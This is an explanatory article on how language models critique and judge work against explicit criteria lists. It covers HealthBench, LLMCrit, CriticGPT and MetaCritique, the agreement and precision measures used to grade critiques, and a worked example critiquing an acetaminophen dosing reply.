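# Using language models to critique work against long, explicit lists of criteria

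## What is criticism against explicit criteria?

In criticism against explicit criteria, a language model checks a piece of work, such as an essay, a program or another model's answer, against standards that someone has already written out. The model then writes down what is wrong and what to change. The standards may be a handful of broad qualities, such as clarity and accuracy, or dozens of concrete requirements. Teachers have long graded essays with scoring guides called rubrics, and AI developers adopted both the practice and the word. They now use rubrics to compare models, train them, and produce feedback that a writer or another model can act on.

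### One answer, three critiques

Suppose a person who weighs 50 kg asks a chatbot how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) to take for a fever and a headache. The chatbot replies that acetaminophen is completely safe, so the person should take two tablets every four to six hours until they feel better. It also advises them to drink plenty of water, rest, and see a doctor if the symptoms last more than a few days.

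A model given no standard might write that the reply is clear and friendly but could give more detail on dosage. That comment is true but of little use to someone rewriting the reply, because it doesn't specify which detail is missing.

The model could next be given five broad qualities to consider: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. These are the five axes of HealthBench, a large set of test conversations about health that OpenAI published in 2025. Because the model has to check the reply for each quality, it will probably notice that the reply ignores the person's weight and that "completely safe" is wrong, since an overdose can damage the liver. It still has to work out for itself what a complete reply would contain.

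With a dozen concrete criteria (invented here, and a physician might well choose others) the result looks more like an inspection report:

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Gives the dose in milligrams | Fail: tablets come in several strengths |
| Relates the dose to a weight of 50 kg | Fail |
| States the interval between doses | Pass |
| States a maximum for 24 hours | Fail |
| Warns that many cold remedies also contain acetaminophen | Fail |
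| Mentions liver disease | Fail |
| Mentions heavy drinking | Fail |
| Refers the person to the package label | Fail |
| Names symptoms that need urgent care, such as a stiff neck | Fail |
| Gives a number of days after which to see a doctor | Fail: "a few" is vague |
| Recommends rest and fluids | Pass |
| Answers the question before giving general advice | Pass |

Nearly every failure points to a sentence that someone could add to the reply. But none of the twelve criteria covers "completely safe", arguably the worst phrase in the reply, so a model that keeps strictly to the list will not criticize it.

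In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) ran a similar comparison using scores instead of written criticism. For each HealthBench question, Qwen models had to score a physician's answer above a deliberately bad one. They did so most reliably with criteria that physicians had written for that question. Both answers often met broader criteria, which produced ties. The test was easy for question-specific criteria, however, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from other, randomly chosen questions.

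### Critics, judges and kinds of rubric

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes model-based evaluation as a function. Its inputs are the work, the criteria, the mode of evaluation (such as scoring one item or comparing two) and, optionally, a correct or exemplary answer for reference. Its outputs are a result, an explanation of that result, and feedback on how to improve the work. Here, a judge is a model that returns the result, with or without the explanation, and a critic is a model that writes feedback, naming faults and suggesting changes. One model can do both jobs, but doing one well does not guarantee doing the other well. For example, a judge may give the reply above a sensible 4 out of 10 but be unable to give its writer useful feedback.

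A criterion is one stated standard that a piece of work can pass or fail, and a criteria list is the whole set. An aspect is a group of related criteria. For example, the criteria that require warnings about liver disease, alcohol and cold remedies all belong to the safety of the dose. A dimension is a broad quality, such as accuracy, that a judge usually scores on a scale. A checklist is a criteria list whose items each have a yes or no answer.

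The names for the different forms of rubric also come from educational assessment, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) adapt them to language models in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, while an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition, so the judge decides only whether something is present, not how much of it there is. For the acetaminophen reply, a holistic rubric yields one mark, an analytic rubric yields five, and an atomic rubric yields the twelve verdicts in the table.

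In the stricter educational usage, a rubric also describes what work looks like at each level of performance (what separates a 2 from a 4 on organisation, for example), so a bare checklist does not qualify. AI researchers mostly ignore the distinction. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of evaluation, allows yes-or-no criteria, ordered scales and unordered categories in the same list.

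Many lists also assign points to criteria, including negative points for dangerous mistakes. In the HealthBench style of scoring that Dhole follows, the judge adds up the points for every criterion that applies and divides by the sum of all the positive points available. An answer that meets a 10-point criterion, misses a 5-point one and incurs a 3-point penalty scores (10 − 3)/15, or 0.47.

### From ten principles to 48,562 criteria

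The early lists were short. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten written principles, in place of human labels for harm, to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic to avoid harmful answers. A model first answered a provocative request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer. The model wrote a critique (the intrusion violates the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal) and used it to rewrite the answer. The cycle could repeat, with a principle drawn at random each time.

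Language-model judges that used a few broad criteria followed in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. Under the standard prompt, the judge had to weigh factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then pick the better of two answers. GPT-4's choices matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On a scale of 1 to 5, one digit, such as 3, tended to dominate, and the resulting ties hid real differences between summaries.

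Two years later the lists were much larger. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. Criteria were useful partly for diagnosis, since a developer can't tell from a single score what to fix. They were also useful because models had spread into tasks such as medical advice and research reports, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Research on written criticism changed similarly, with studies such as LLMCrit giving critics full lists of guidelines.

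Written criteria can also help people oversee capable models. Training on human preferences typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly understand the combined effect of so many. People can read a written principle, dispute it and change it. Bai and colleagues also expect AI systems to match or exceed humans at more and more tasks, and human overseers to need other models' help checking the work. They acknowledge that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made. Stating the criteria partly addresses this, because an overseer at least knows what the checking model was told to look for.

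This is an argument for short lists, though, and hardly anyone will read all 48,562 of HealthBench's criteria either. HealthBench partly avoids the objection because an average conversation has only about ten criteria of its own, which a person can read.

### What "a long list" can mean

HealthBench has a very large number of criteria in total but a modest number for any one conversation, so its length depends on which number is used. The number of criteria is also only one of several choices in building a list, and these choices are often not distinguished in discussions of "detailed rubrics".

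Lists of criteria differ in specificity as well as length. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a criterion that asks for acetaminophen guidance for a user who weighs 50 kg with one that asks for "all relevant clinical facts". A judge must already know all the relevant facts to apply the broad criterion, whereas the narrow one specifies what to look for. Two broad criteria may therefore demand more of a judge than twenty narrow ones.

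A criterion can also be shared, which means it applies to every piece of work of a kind, or task-specific, which means it was written for one question or assignment. Shared criteria tend to be vague, but they can be concrete. For example, "Gives the dose in milligrams" fits thousands of questions about medicines. The evaluation system in *RubricsTree* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It has one shared catalogue of health criteria, each with a condition for its use, and a model selects the relevant ones for each question.

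In batch checking, one call to the model covers several criteria or all of them. In one-at-a-time checking, each criterion gets its own call. Rao and Callison-Burch use separate calls, in part to limit the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the verdict on each item. Their test of three research systems on 65 questions required 5,586 separate verdicts, because two judges checked each system against 931 criteria, about 14 per question. Methods also varied for the short lists of 2022 and 2023. Zheng and colleagues put six factors into one prompt, Liu and colleagues used a prompt for each dimension, and Bai and colleagues drew one principle per round.

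This makes experiments hard to interpret. When Dhole moved from five axes to 37 shared criteria and then to criteria for the individual question, how many criteria there were, how specific they were and whether questions shared them all changed at once. The judges improved, but the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Measuring faults found and agreement

Precision and recall are useful measures of written criticism. Suppose an expert finds ten real faults in the acetaminophen reply, and a critic makes six complaints, of which four match the expert's. Precision is the share of complaints that are correct, 4/6 or 0.67. The other two are false complaints, which object to something that meets the criterion. Recall, one measure of coverage, is the share of real faults that the critic found, 4/10 or 0.40. A critic can raise recall by complaining about everything, but this lowers precision,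 so researchers often combine the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. In this example, F1 is 0.50.

These figures depend on what counts as a match. Skalnes and colleagues used a version of F1 to compare model-written lists with expert-written ones. The score fell from around 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when they gave the matching model a stricter definition of similarity.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely the order of a judge's scores matches the order of a human's. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pieces of work and d is the difference between the two ranks of a piece. If a human ranks five essays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge swaps only the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. Liu and colleagues' GPT-4 judge averaged a ρ of 0.514 on news summaries.

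A judge can be too generous and still have a high ρ, because ρ compares only the order of the scores. On 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.79 on four scaled criteria, although the judge chose exactly the right level only 38% to 58% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. A second judge might match the table's verdicts on ten of the twelve criteria, but accept "a few days" as a time limit and fail the reply for opening with reassurance instead of an answer. The two judges would agree 83% of the time, but most of the verdicts are failures, so even careless judges would often agree. Of the 24 verdicts, 6 are passes and 18 are failures, so two drawn at random would differ 39% of the time. The judges differ 17% of the time. Alpha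 is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which here is 1 − 0.167/0.391, or 0.57.

Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing data and ordered scales. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, also corrects for chance agreement. In the test of research systems, the two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53. Human raters can agree much less. Liu and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.07 among people who compared human-written with machine-written summaries. When human raters agree this little, a judge's failure to match them is weak evidence that the judge is bad.

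For numerical scores, many studies use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. If one judge gives three essays 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 4, 6 and 8, the essays' average scores are 3, 5 and 7, with a variance of 4. The judges' averages are 4 and 6, with a variance of 2, and nothing else varies. The intraclass correlation is therefore 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, while Spearman's ρ for the same scores is 1. Another version of the intraclass correlation ignores constant differences in severity between judges and would also give 1 here, so an intraclass correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers computed.

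## How is the quality of a critique measured?

Agreement measures compare verdicts and scores, so they don't detect when a judge reaches the right verdict for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asked for ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress. A human expert preferred the second of two answers, noting that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that the second left out the "in advance" idea. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also preferred the second answer, so they would score equally on agreement with the expert's verdict. But o3 made three of the expert's four points and o3-mini made none. The smaller model praised the second answer's emoji, labels and mention of the character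 limit, but didn't check the length of either answer.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Luck explains some of this, because a comparison usually has only two possible outcomes and a judge that guesses will be right about half the time. A maths problem has many possible answers, so bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct verdict, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model. Some of these critiques contained errors, and others dwelt on trivia and missed the main fault. However, a critique counted as flawed if it was too unlike the human one, so the figures probably include some critiques that made sound points the human didn't.

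Checking that a critique's reasons support its verdict doesn't help much in measuring its quality, because a judge can argue coherently for the wrong answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons that twelve judges gave for preferring one of two answers. Annotators then read some of these reasons without seeing the answers, and said which answer the judge seemed to prefer. Where the judge had disagreed with the human label, the annotators named the judge's choice for 87% of the explanations and the human's choice for only 2%.

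*Judging the Justification* (2026) scores the soundness and coverage of the reasons separately from their support for the verdict. In one of its examples, two explanations favour the right answer and get nearly the same score for support, but one identifies a conversion error in the losing answer while the other calls the erroneous result correct.

### Four tests in sequence

To find out whether feedback is any good, researchers have to grade the feedback itself. Yuan, Liu and Gallé (2024), in *LLMCrit*, did this for feedback on the introductions of research papers, Python code and Reddit posts, with Claude 2 as the grader. When they asked Claude 2 in a single step whether a piece of feedback was helpful, its answers often differed from human ones. They then looked at how feedback fails and split the question into four tests. Only feedback that passes one test goes on to the next. Applied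 to the acetaminophen reply, they work like this:

1. Validity: is the text feedback at all? "A medical answer should state the dose" is general advice, so it fails.
2. Contextualization: is it about this piece of work? A critic with sample critiques in its prompt sometimes criticizes the sample text instead.
3. Constructiveness: does it offer a criticism or suggestion on the criterion? "The dosing advice is easy to follow" does not.
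4. Helpfulness: would it help the writer? "Say more about dosage" is too vague, and "the reply gives no interval between doses" is false, so both fail.

Each percentage has a different denominator, so the last one is easy to misread. Suppose one critic comments on 20 criteria, 18 of them usefully, and another comments on 60, 42 of them usefully. The first has a helpfulness rate of 90% and the second only 70%, but the second gives the writer more than twice as many useful comments. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report the total number of criteria with useful criticism, which rose in every test when critics received a criteria list.

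Two researchers checked the grader, Claude 2, on 300 pieces of feedback per test. Where they agreed with each other, Claude 2 matched them 96.5% of the time on validity, 94.2% on contextualization, 95.2% on constructiveness and 88.5% on helpfulness. The researchers disagreed about helpfulness on roughly one sample in ten, presumably the hardest ones, so they and Claude 2 all agreed on only about 79% of samples on that test (0.897 × 0.885). This disagreement matters because helpfulness is the only test that screens out false complaints. Claude 2 also graded some of its own feedback, because it was one of the critics tested on the code task.

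Self-grading may have affected other early results. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a test in which feedback on student programs had to identify every issue, identify at least one, and invent none. GPT-4's feedback met all three requirements in 99% of cases, compared with about 70% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was also the judge.

### Checking a critique claim by claim

A critique can contain one excellent point and one false one, and a single grade hides this. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, had critics list faults one at a time. Each entry gives the fault's location, a description, the criterion it breaks, its severity and a suggested revision. GPT-4 then checks every entry and assigns penalty points:

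| Problem with the complaint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The passage has no such fault | 5 |
| The description of the fault is inaccurate | 4 |
| The suggested revision is unreasonable or adds an error | 4 |
| It cites the wrong criterion | 2 |
| It gets the severity wrong | 1 |
| The suggestion is reasonable but would not improve the work | 1 |

The points add up, and a lower total is better. The heavy penalty for false complaints seems sensible, because a writer who acts on one may damage good work. But missing a fault carries no penalty, so a critic could get a perfect score of zero by writing nothing.

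*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces MetaCritique, a method that measures both whether a critique is factually correct and how much it omits. It splits the critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Precision is the share of these statements that are factually correct. Recall is the share of statements in a reference critique, written by GPT-4, that the tested critique contains or implies. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

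On 200 critiques by language models, MetaCritique's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human scores, compared with 0.38 when GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7. This comparison favors MetaCritique because the people who produced the human scores followed the same procedure, with the same statements and GPT-4 references. The result shows that GPT-4 can carry out the procedure much as people do, but not that the procedure captures what a writer needs, although critiques with higher scores did lead to better revisions.

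The method's weak point is its reliance on a reference critique. GPT-4's references averaged seven statements, while human critiques averaged 3.3. Human critics had the highest precision on the leaderboard (83%) but a lower F1 than GPT-3.5 (64% against 69%), at least partly because they wrote less. Sun and colleagues also say that recall is a poor measure for creative tasks, since a story can prompt many good suggestions and no reference will contain them all.

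An incomplete reference list can make sound complaints look false. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which tests systems that look for unstated limitations in research papers, examined 100 complaints that matched nothing in the reference list. It found that 40% were correct but more specific than the list, another 27% were plausibly valid, and only 13% were plainly wrong. The researchers classified their own system's output, so they may have been generous, but precision measured against a fixed list clearly understates the share of complaints that are sound.

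An average can also hide large differences between criteria. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), language models looked for faults in software requirements. Their median precision was 1.00 for complaints about correctness, 0.33 for complaints that a requirement was incomplete, and 0.29 for complaints that it combined several requirements in one. A developer could safely act on the complaints about correctness but would need to check the others.

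Models seem to judge a critique more accurately when they can compare it with a human one, even an imperfect one. In a small test on 49 critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether each critique was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, accuracy rose to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% for GPT-5 mini.

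### Planting faults

Researchers can avoid some arguments about what counts as a fault by planting one themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing their source. They judged whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick or contained a fake problem.

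A critic's catch rate is hard to interpret without a count of its false complaints. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The models also produced more nitpicks and invented more bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. The researchers could adjust this trade-off with a search procedure that favoured longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would be most useful to readers.

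False complaints are hard to count because work usually has faults that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses 30 pieces of work with five planted errors each, and counts every other complaint as false even if it identifies a genuine fault. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in research papers, avoids this problem by measuring only recall. However, a language model writes the errors, which may make them unusually easy for model critics to spot. A manual check found that only 82.5% of the planted errors were valid, so a critic can lose marks for not reporting something that isn't wrong.

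Planted faults may differ from the ones that matter in practice. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the planted bugs were more severe than natural bugs and harder for people to find. Known bugs from real projects are more realistic, but they include only bugs that somebody noticed and chose to fix. *PROBE* (2026) found that leading coding agents find different bugs from the ones that maintainers fix.

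### How the measures can disagree

Suppose the acetaminophen reply originally called the drug safe at the recommended dose, and a researcher planted a fault by changing this to "completely safe". The reply now has ten faults, the planted one and the nine failures in the earlier table of twelve criteria.

One critic makes two correct complaints, objecting to "completely safe" and asking for a 24-hour maximum. Another critic works through the twelve criteria and makes eight complaints. Six are correct: the reply doesn't give the dose in milligrams, state a 24-hour maximum, warn about cold remedies, mention heavy drinking, name urgent symptoms or say how many days to wait. The other two, that the reply gives no interval between doses and doesn't recommend fluids, are false.

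On the layered tests, the long critique comments on 8 of the 12 criteria (67%), and 6 of its 8 comments are helpful (75%). It gets 10 penalty points for its two false complaints under Lan and colleagues' scheme. If each complaint counts as one claim and the ten faults are the reference, its precision is 6/8 and its recall is 6/10, for an F1 of 0.67. The short critique has perfect precision but a recall of 2/10, so its F1 is 0.33. It also does badly on the layered tests, because only one of its complaints concerns a criterion on the list.

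| Measure | Short critique | Long critique |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria with a helpful complaint | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Penalty points | 0 | 10 |
| F1 over claims | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Planted fault | Caught | Missed |
| False complaints | 0 | 2 |

The long critique does better on the layered tests and F1, while the short one does better on penalties and the planted fault. Which is better depends largely on how serious a fault the phrase "completely safe" is. F1 gives it the same weight as a missing warning about cold remedies. If it is the phrase most likely to hurt someone, the short critique is arguably more valuable, even though it doesn't mention most of the reply's faults.

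### Which critique do people prefer?

Another option is to ask people which critique is better. They can weigh severity, accuracy and clarity together, but they don't always weigh them the same way. McAleese and colleagues' raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs, but two raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug, and more still about whether a critique had caught it. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

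Fluent critiques have an advantage because raters can judge style more easily than accuracy. McAleese and colleagues warn that style can inflate preference rates, and that raters may struggle to check obscure claims and may not notice what a critique leaves out. An experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) supports the last point. Participants read models' reasoning about moral questions, some of it deliberately flawed, and noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. Their trust also depended more on whether they agreed with the conclusion than on whether they had detected an error.

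Flattery could work for the same reason. A writer who thinks an essay is nearly finished will probably find a critic who agrees more convincing than one who asks for a new argument. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test critiques of people's own work, but it is a good reason not to judge critiques only by the writer's satisfaction.

### Does the critique lead to better work?

Feedback is usually meant to improve something, so researchers can also measure a critique by having a model revise the work and then scoring the revision. *CriticBench* (2024) scores a critique only by whether the critic correctly labels an answer as right or wrong, so a critic could score well without a useful explanation. *RealCritic* (2025) instead scores the critique by the accuracy of the solution that a model writes after reading it. This method needs no reference critique, and false complaints lower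 the score only to the extent that they make the solution worse, so complaints the model ignores have no effect.

When a critique is scored by the quality of the revision it leads to, the score depends on the reviser as well as the critic. A strong reviser may fix an error that the critique never mentioned, and a weak one may fail to follow good advice. A fair test therefore includes a revision made without a critique, and preferably uses several revisers. Lan and colleagues had four small models each revise every answer eight times and averaged the scores of the 32 revisions. They kept a pair of critiques for training only if the supposedly better one also led to better revisions.

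Revision scores can also depend on whether the critique reveals the answer. In *CriticEval* (2024), one model revised answers to tasks with objective solutions using feedback from different sources. Human feedback scored only slightly higher for quality than the model's own feedback (8.0 versus 7.5), but the revisions scored 50 with human feedback and 10 with the model's own. The quality scale may miss important differences, or the human critics may have stated the right answer, which the model then copied.

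CriticEval measures how well a critic's scores correlate with human ones, the quality of its written feedback, the pass rate of revisions on maths and code, and the general quality of revisions. A critic can improve on one measure without improving on another. In one of Lan and colleagues' experiments, further training raised the score for written feedback from 5.7 to 6.1 out of 10, while the pass rate of revisions stayed at about 19%.

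An average improvement can hide cases in which the critique made things worse. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedback improved 73.2% of answers, left 20.1% at the same level and made 6.7% worse. *FeedEval* (2026) grades feedback on essays for specificity, helpfulness and validity, compares the grades with those of experts, and checks whether highly graded feedback leads to better revisions.

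### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Critics' measured performance varies widely across recent benchmarks, partly because the benchmarks set very different tasks. The best results come from short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave matched correct and faulty programs in Python and Java to six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 99.5% of their explanations located the planted defect, according to model judges. Of their fixes, 93.1% passed the program's tests and 85.1% passed the strictest tests. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the share of correct programs that the models rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%.

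An earlier study of the same question, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), found much larger increases, averaging 18.8 percentage points by Farrag's calculation. Farrag used newer models, but also found errors in the benchmark. Part of the released test code never ran its own checks, and 79 programs that had passed an initial audit contained real defects. A correct complaint about one of these programs would have counted as a false one.

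Models do much worse when they are not asked to look for faults. *RPCBench* (2026) gives models requests for recommendations, some of which rest on a false premise. On 400 matched pairs of requests, eleven models detected 49% of the false premises and wrongly flagged only 0.55% of the sound requests. When they detected a flaw, they could usually locate it and respond sensibly. Qwen3.5-Plus had the highest combined score on the benchmark, 0.53 out of 1.

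Models also miss most of the reasons that humans give. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' test of 19 models, the best gave about 40% of the human experts' reasons, with a limit of five reasons per comparison. PRIMEAPE measures coverage differently. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage there, at 39%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons were the most consistent with its own verdicts. Most of these models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

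Other benchmarks cover different kinds of work. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) tests models that handle images as well as text, and scores their verdicts, written critiques, corrections and preferences separately. *PRISM* (2026) compares model-written peer reviews of research papers with human ones by extracting individual claims from each review. Experts who audited the extraction found that only 42% of the claims extracted as being about novelty actually were. Removing the rest substantially changed the ranking of reviewers on novelty, but correcting the extraction did not change their ranking on finding flaws.

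## What changes when a critic is given the full list of criteria?

LLMCrit, the 2024 study behind the four-layer measure of feedback, was the first direct test of giving a critic the full list of criteria. Earlier critics used either a few principles or many criteria on one subject, such as safety. Yuan and colleagues wanted a critic to apply everything in a good guide to the task, and they expected two difficulties. Experts rarely write their standards as a list, so someone has to extract them from books and style guides. A critic may also overlook or misapply items on a long list, especially those that take expertise to understand.

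Every critic tested made useful comments on more of the criteria when it was given the list, in one case six times as many. But critics with the list also got more chances to comment, and the scoring favoured critics that complained a lot, so the size of the improvement is hard to trust.

### From style guide to feedback

The first two of the method's four steps are to collect guidelines that practitioners already respect and to turn them into criteria. Yuan and colleagues treated each section of a guideline as an aspect, such as exception handling in a program, and had Claude 2 extract criteria from it. They told the model to add nothing from its own knowledge.

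| Work to criticize | Source of the guidelines | Aspects | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions of research papers | Scribbr, a website with advice on academic writing | 5 | 11 |
| Python programs | Google's Python style guide | 14 | 47 |
| Posts in WritingPrompts, a Reddit community for story ideas | The community's rules and advice, and Reddit's own policies | 6 | 25 |

One criterion for programs is that the code should report bad arguments with Python's built-in exception classes, such as ValueError, and not with generic exceptions or "assert" statements. The researchers picked aspects of programs that standard automated tools can't easily check. Their only other work on the criteria was removing duplicates, which took about half an hour for all 83.

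The third step is to build demonstrations that pair a sample text with good feedback on it. For each one, the researchers drew a random pattern of passes and failures. If an aspect had three criteria and the pattern was pass, fail, pass, Claude 2 rewrote a real program to break the second criterion and meet the other two, and a researcher corrected the result. Given the altered program and the criterion it broke, Claude 2 then wrote feedback, which a researcher also corrected. The researchers started from human texts because models that wrote samples from scratch produced crude, unnatural errors. Editing the 332 demonstrations took about 44 hours.

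In the fourth step, the critic writes its feedback one aspect at a time. For a program, it answers 14 prompts, each containing the program, one section of the style guide and that section's criteria. The 14 answers are then combined into the final critique. Together the prompts cover all 47 criteria, but each contains only between three and four on average.

### What the criteria added

Yuan and colleagues tested seven models as critics on 100 texts per task, after Claude 2 had altered half of the texts to break some of the criteria. They tested GPT-4 on all three tasks. The critics received the text alone, with criteria, with demonstrations, or with both.

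Criteria raised constructiveness, the share of criteria on which the critic offered a criticism or suggestion, by 25.8 percentage points on average and by 44.6 at most. The researchers also counted how many criteria received helpful criticism across the 100 texts. With 11 criteria and 100 introductions, for instance, the highest possible total is 1,100. GPT-4's totals, with their share of the maximum, were:

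| Task | Maximum | Nothing | Criteria | Demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 1,100 | 542 (49%) | 983 (89%) | 666 (61%) | 656 (60%) |
| Reddit posts | 2,500 | 589 (24%) | 1,267 (51%) | 904 (36%) | 873 (35%) |
| Programs | 4,700 | 481 (10%) | 1,494 (32%) | 1,043 (22%) | 1,120 (24%) |

A good program meets most of the 47 criteria, and a perfect critic would have nothing to say about those, so its share would be well below 100%. GPT-4's 10% without criteria therefore doesn't mean that it missed 90% of the faults, and the right percentage is unknown.

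The increase varied widely between models and tasks. On Reddit posts, the smallest model, Together-7B, went only from 152 to 200. On programs, CodeLlama-13B, a small open model trained on code, went from 297 to 1,904.

The gains were also uneven across criteria. When critiquing programs, critics with the list made more criticisms under most criteria, but the increase was largest for those they already raised fairly often without it. This suggests that the list worked partly as a reminder of standards the critics already knew, and did less to teach them unfamiliar ones.

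### Teaching criteria by example

Demonstrations seem like a good way to teach a criterion because they show what breaking it looks like and how a good critic responds. Compared with giving the critic nothing, they raised the share of helpful criticisms by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 13.7 at most. When the critic reviewed programs, they also spread the helpful criticisms more evenly across the criteria.

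Critics given demonstrations made fewer criticisms than critics given criteria. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this is because the feedback in the demonstrations contains praise, which the critics imitated. Their prompts for making the sample programs support this explanation. Two told Claude 2 to break criteria and two told it to follow them, so a critic saw a good deal of feedback on sound work.

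Some critics also confused the sample with the text they were supposed to review, especially for introductions, where the samples were long. Without demonstrations or criteria, 80% of Together-7B's valid feedback was about the right introduction. This fell to 38% with demonstrations and 26% with both. GPT-4 fell only from 100% to 94% with demonstrations. The problem has probably shrunk since, because current models handle long prompts much better than the small models of 2023.

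Critics given both criteria and demonstrations did better than critics given criteria alone in only one of the twelve combinations of model and task, Together-7B on Reddit posts. The demonstrations took 44 hours of editing and the criteria took half an hour, so the improvement was too limited to justify the extra work. Yuan and colleagues conclude that criteria alone are a reasonable choice in practice.

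### How much of the gain came from the criteria?

A critic with no criteria wrote one piece of feedback on each text. In the other three conditions, it wrote one piece for each aspect, so an introduction got 5, a post got 6 and a program got 14. The researchers sampled five drafts of each piece of feedback and kept the one most similar to the others. For each program, the critic therefore wrote 5 drafts in the first condition and 70 in each of the other three.

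Without the criteria, GPT-4 gave one piece of feedback on each program and criticized it on 5.1 criteria on average. With them, it criticized 15.8 across 14 pieces of feedback, or just over one per piece. Some of this increase may come from the extra prompts, since anyone asked fourteen times what is wrong with a program will probably mention more than someone asked once. Extra prompts can raise the count even when the list stays the same. GPT-4 criticized Reddit posts on 57.5% of the criteria with one prompt per aspect and on 69.5% with one prompt per criterion.

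The condition with demonstrations alone partly controls for the number of prompts, because it used as many as the condition with criteria. When critiquing programs, GPT-4 improved a little over half as much with demonstrations as with criteria, and Claude 2 improved nearly as much (1,396 helpful criticisms, against 1,436 with criteria and 334 with neither). But the sample feedback in demonstrations indirectly reveals the criteria, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of knowing the criteria. LLMCrit has no condition that asks for comments on each aspect by name ("comment on the exception handling") without supplying any criteria, which would be a better control.

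The prompts for programs and posts also differed in wording. A critic without criteria had to discuss "strengths and weaknesses", while a critic with criteria had to write a "critique". This difference may explain some of the extra criticism, but not all of it, because GPT-4's total still rose by 81% for introductions, where the wording was the same in both conditions.

### A count that rewards complaining

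Another problem with the scoring is that a critic earns credit for commenting on a criterion even if the work meets it. For example, the acetaminophen reply passes the criterion "recommends rest and fluids", but a critic could still suggest that it say how much water to drink. Under its instructions, the grader would probably count that suggestion as helpful because it is specific, easy to act on and not factually wrong. The grader is told to reject false complaints, but it has no list of real faults to check them against.

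The totals for introductions suggest that this happened often. GPT-4 made 983 helpful criticisms out of a possible 1,100, so a criterion drew none in only 117 cases. Even if all 117 were among the 50 unaltered introductions, GPT-4 must have made helpful criticisms of those introductions under at least 79% of the criteria. They came from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the criteria cover basics such as identifying the subject. Some of the introductions were surely weak, but it is hard to believe that they failed four-fifths of the criteria.

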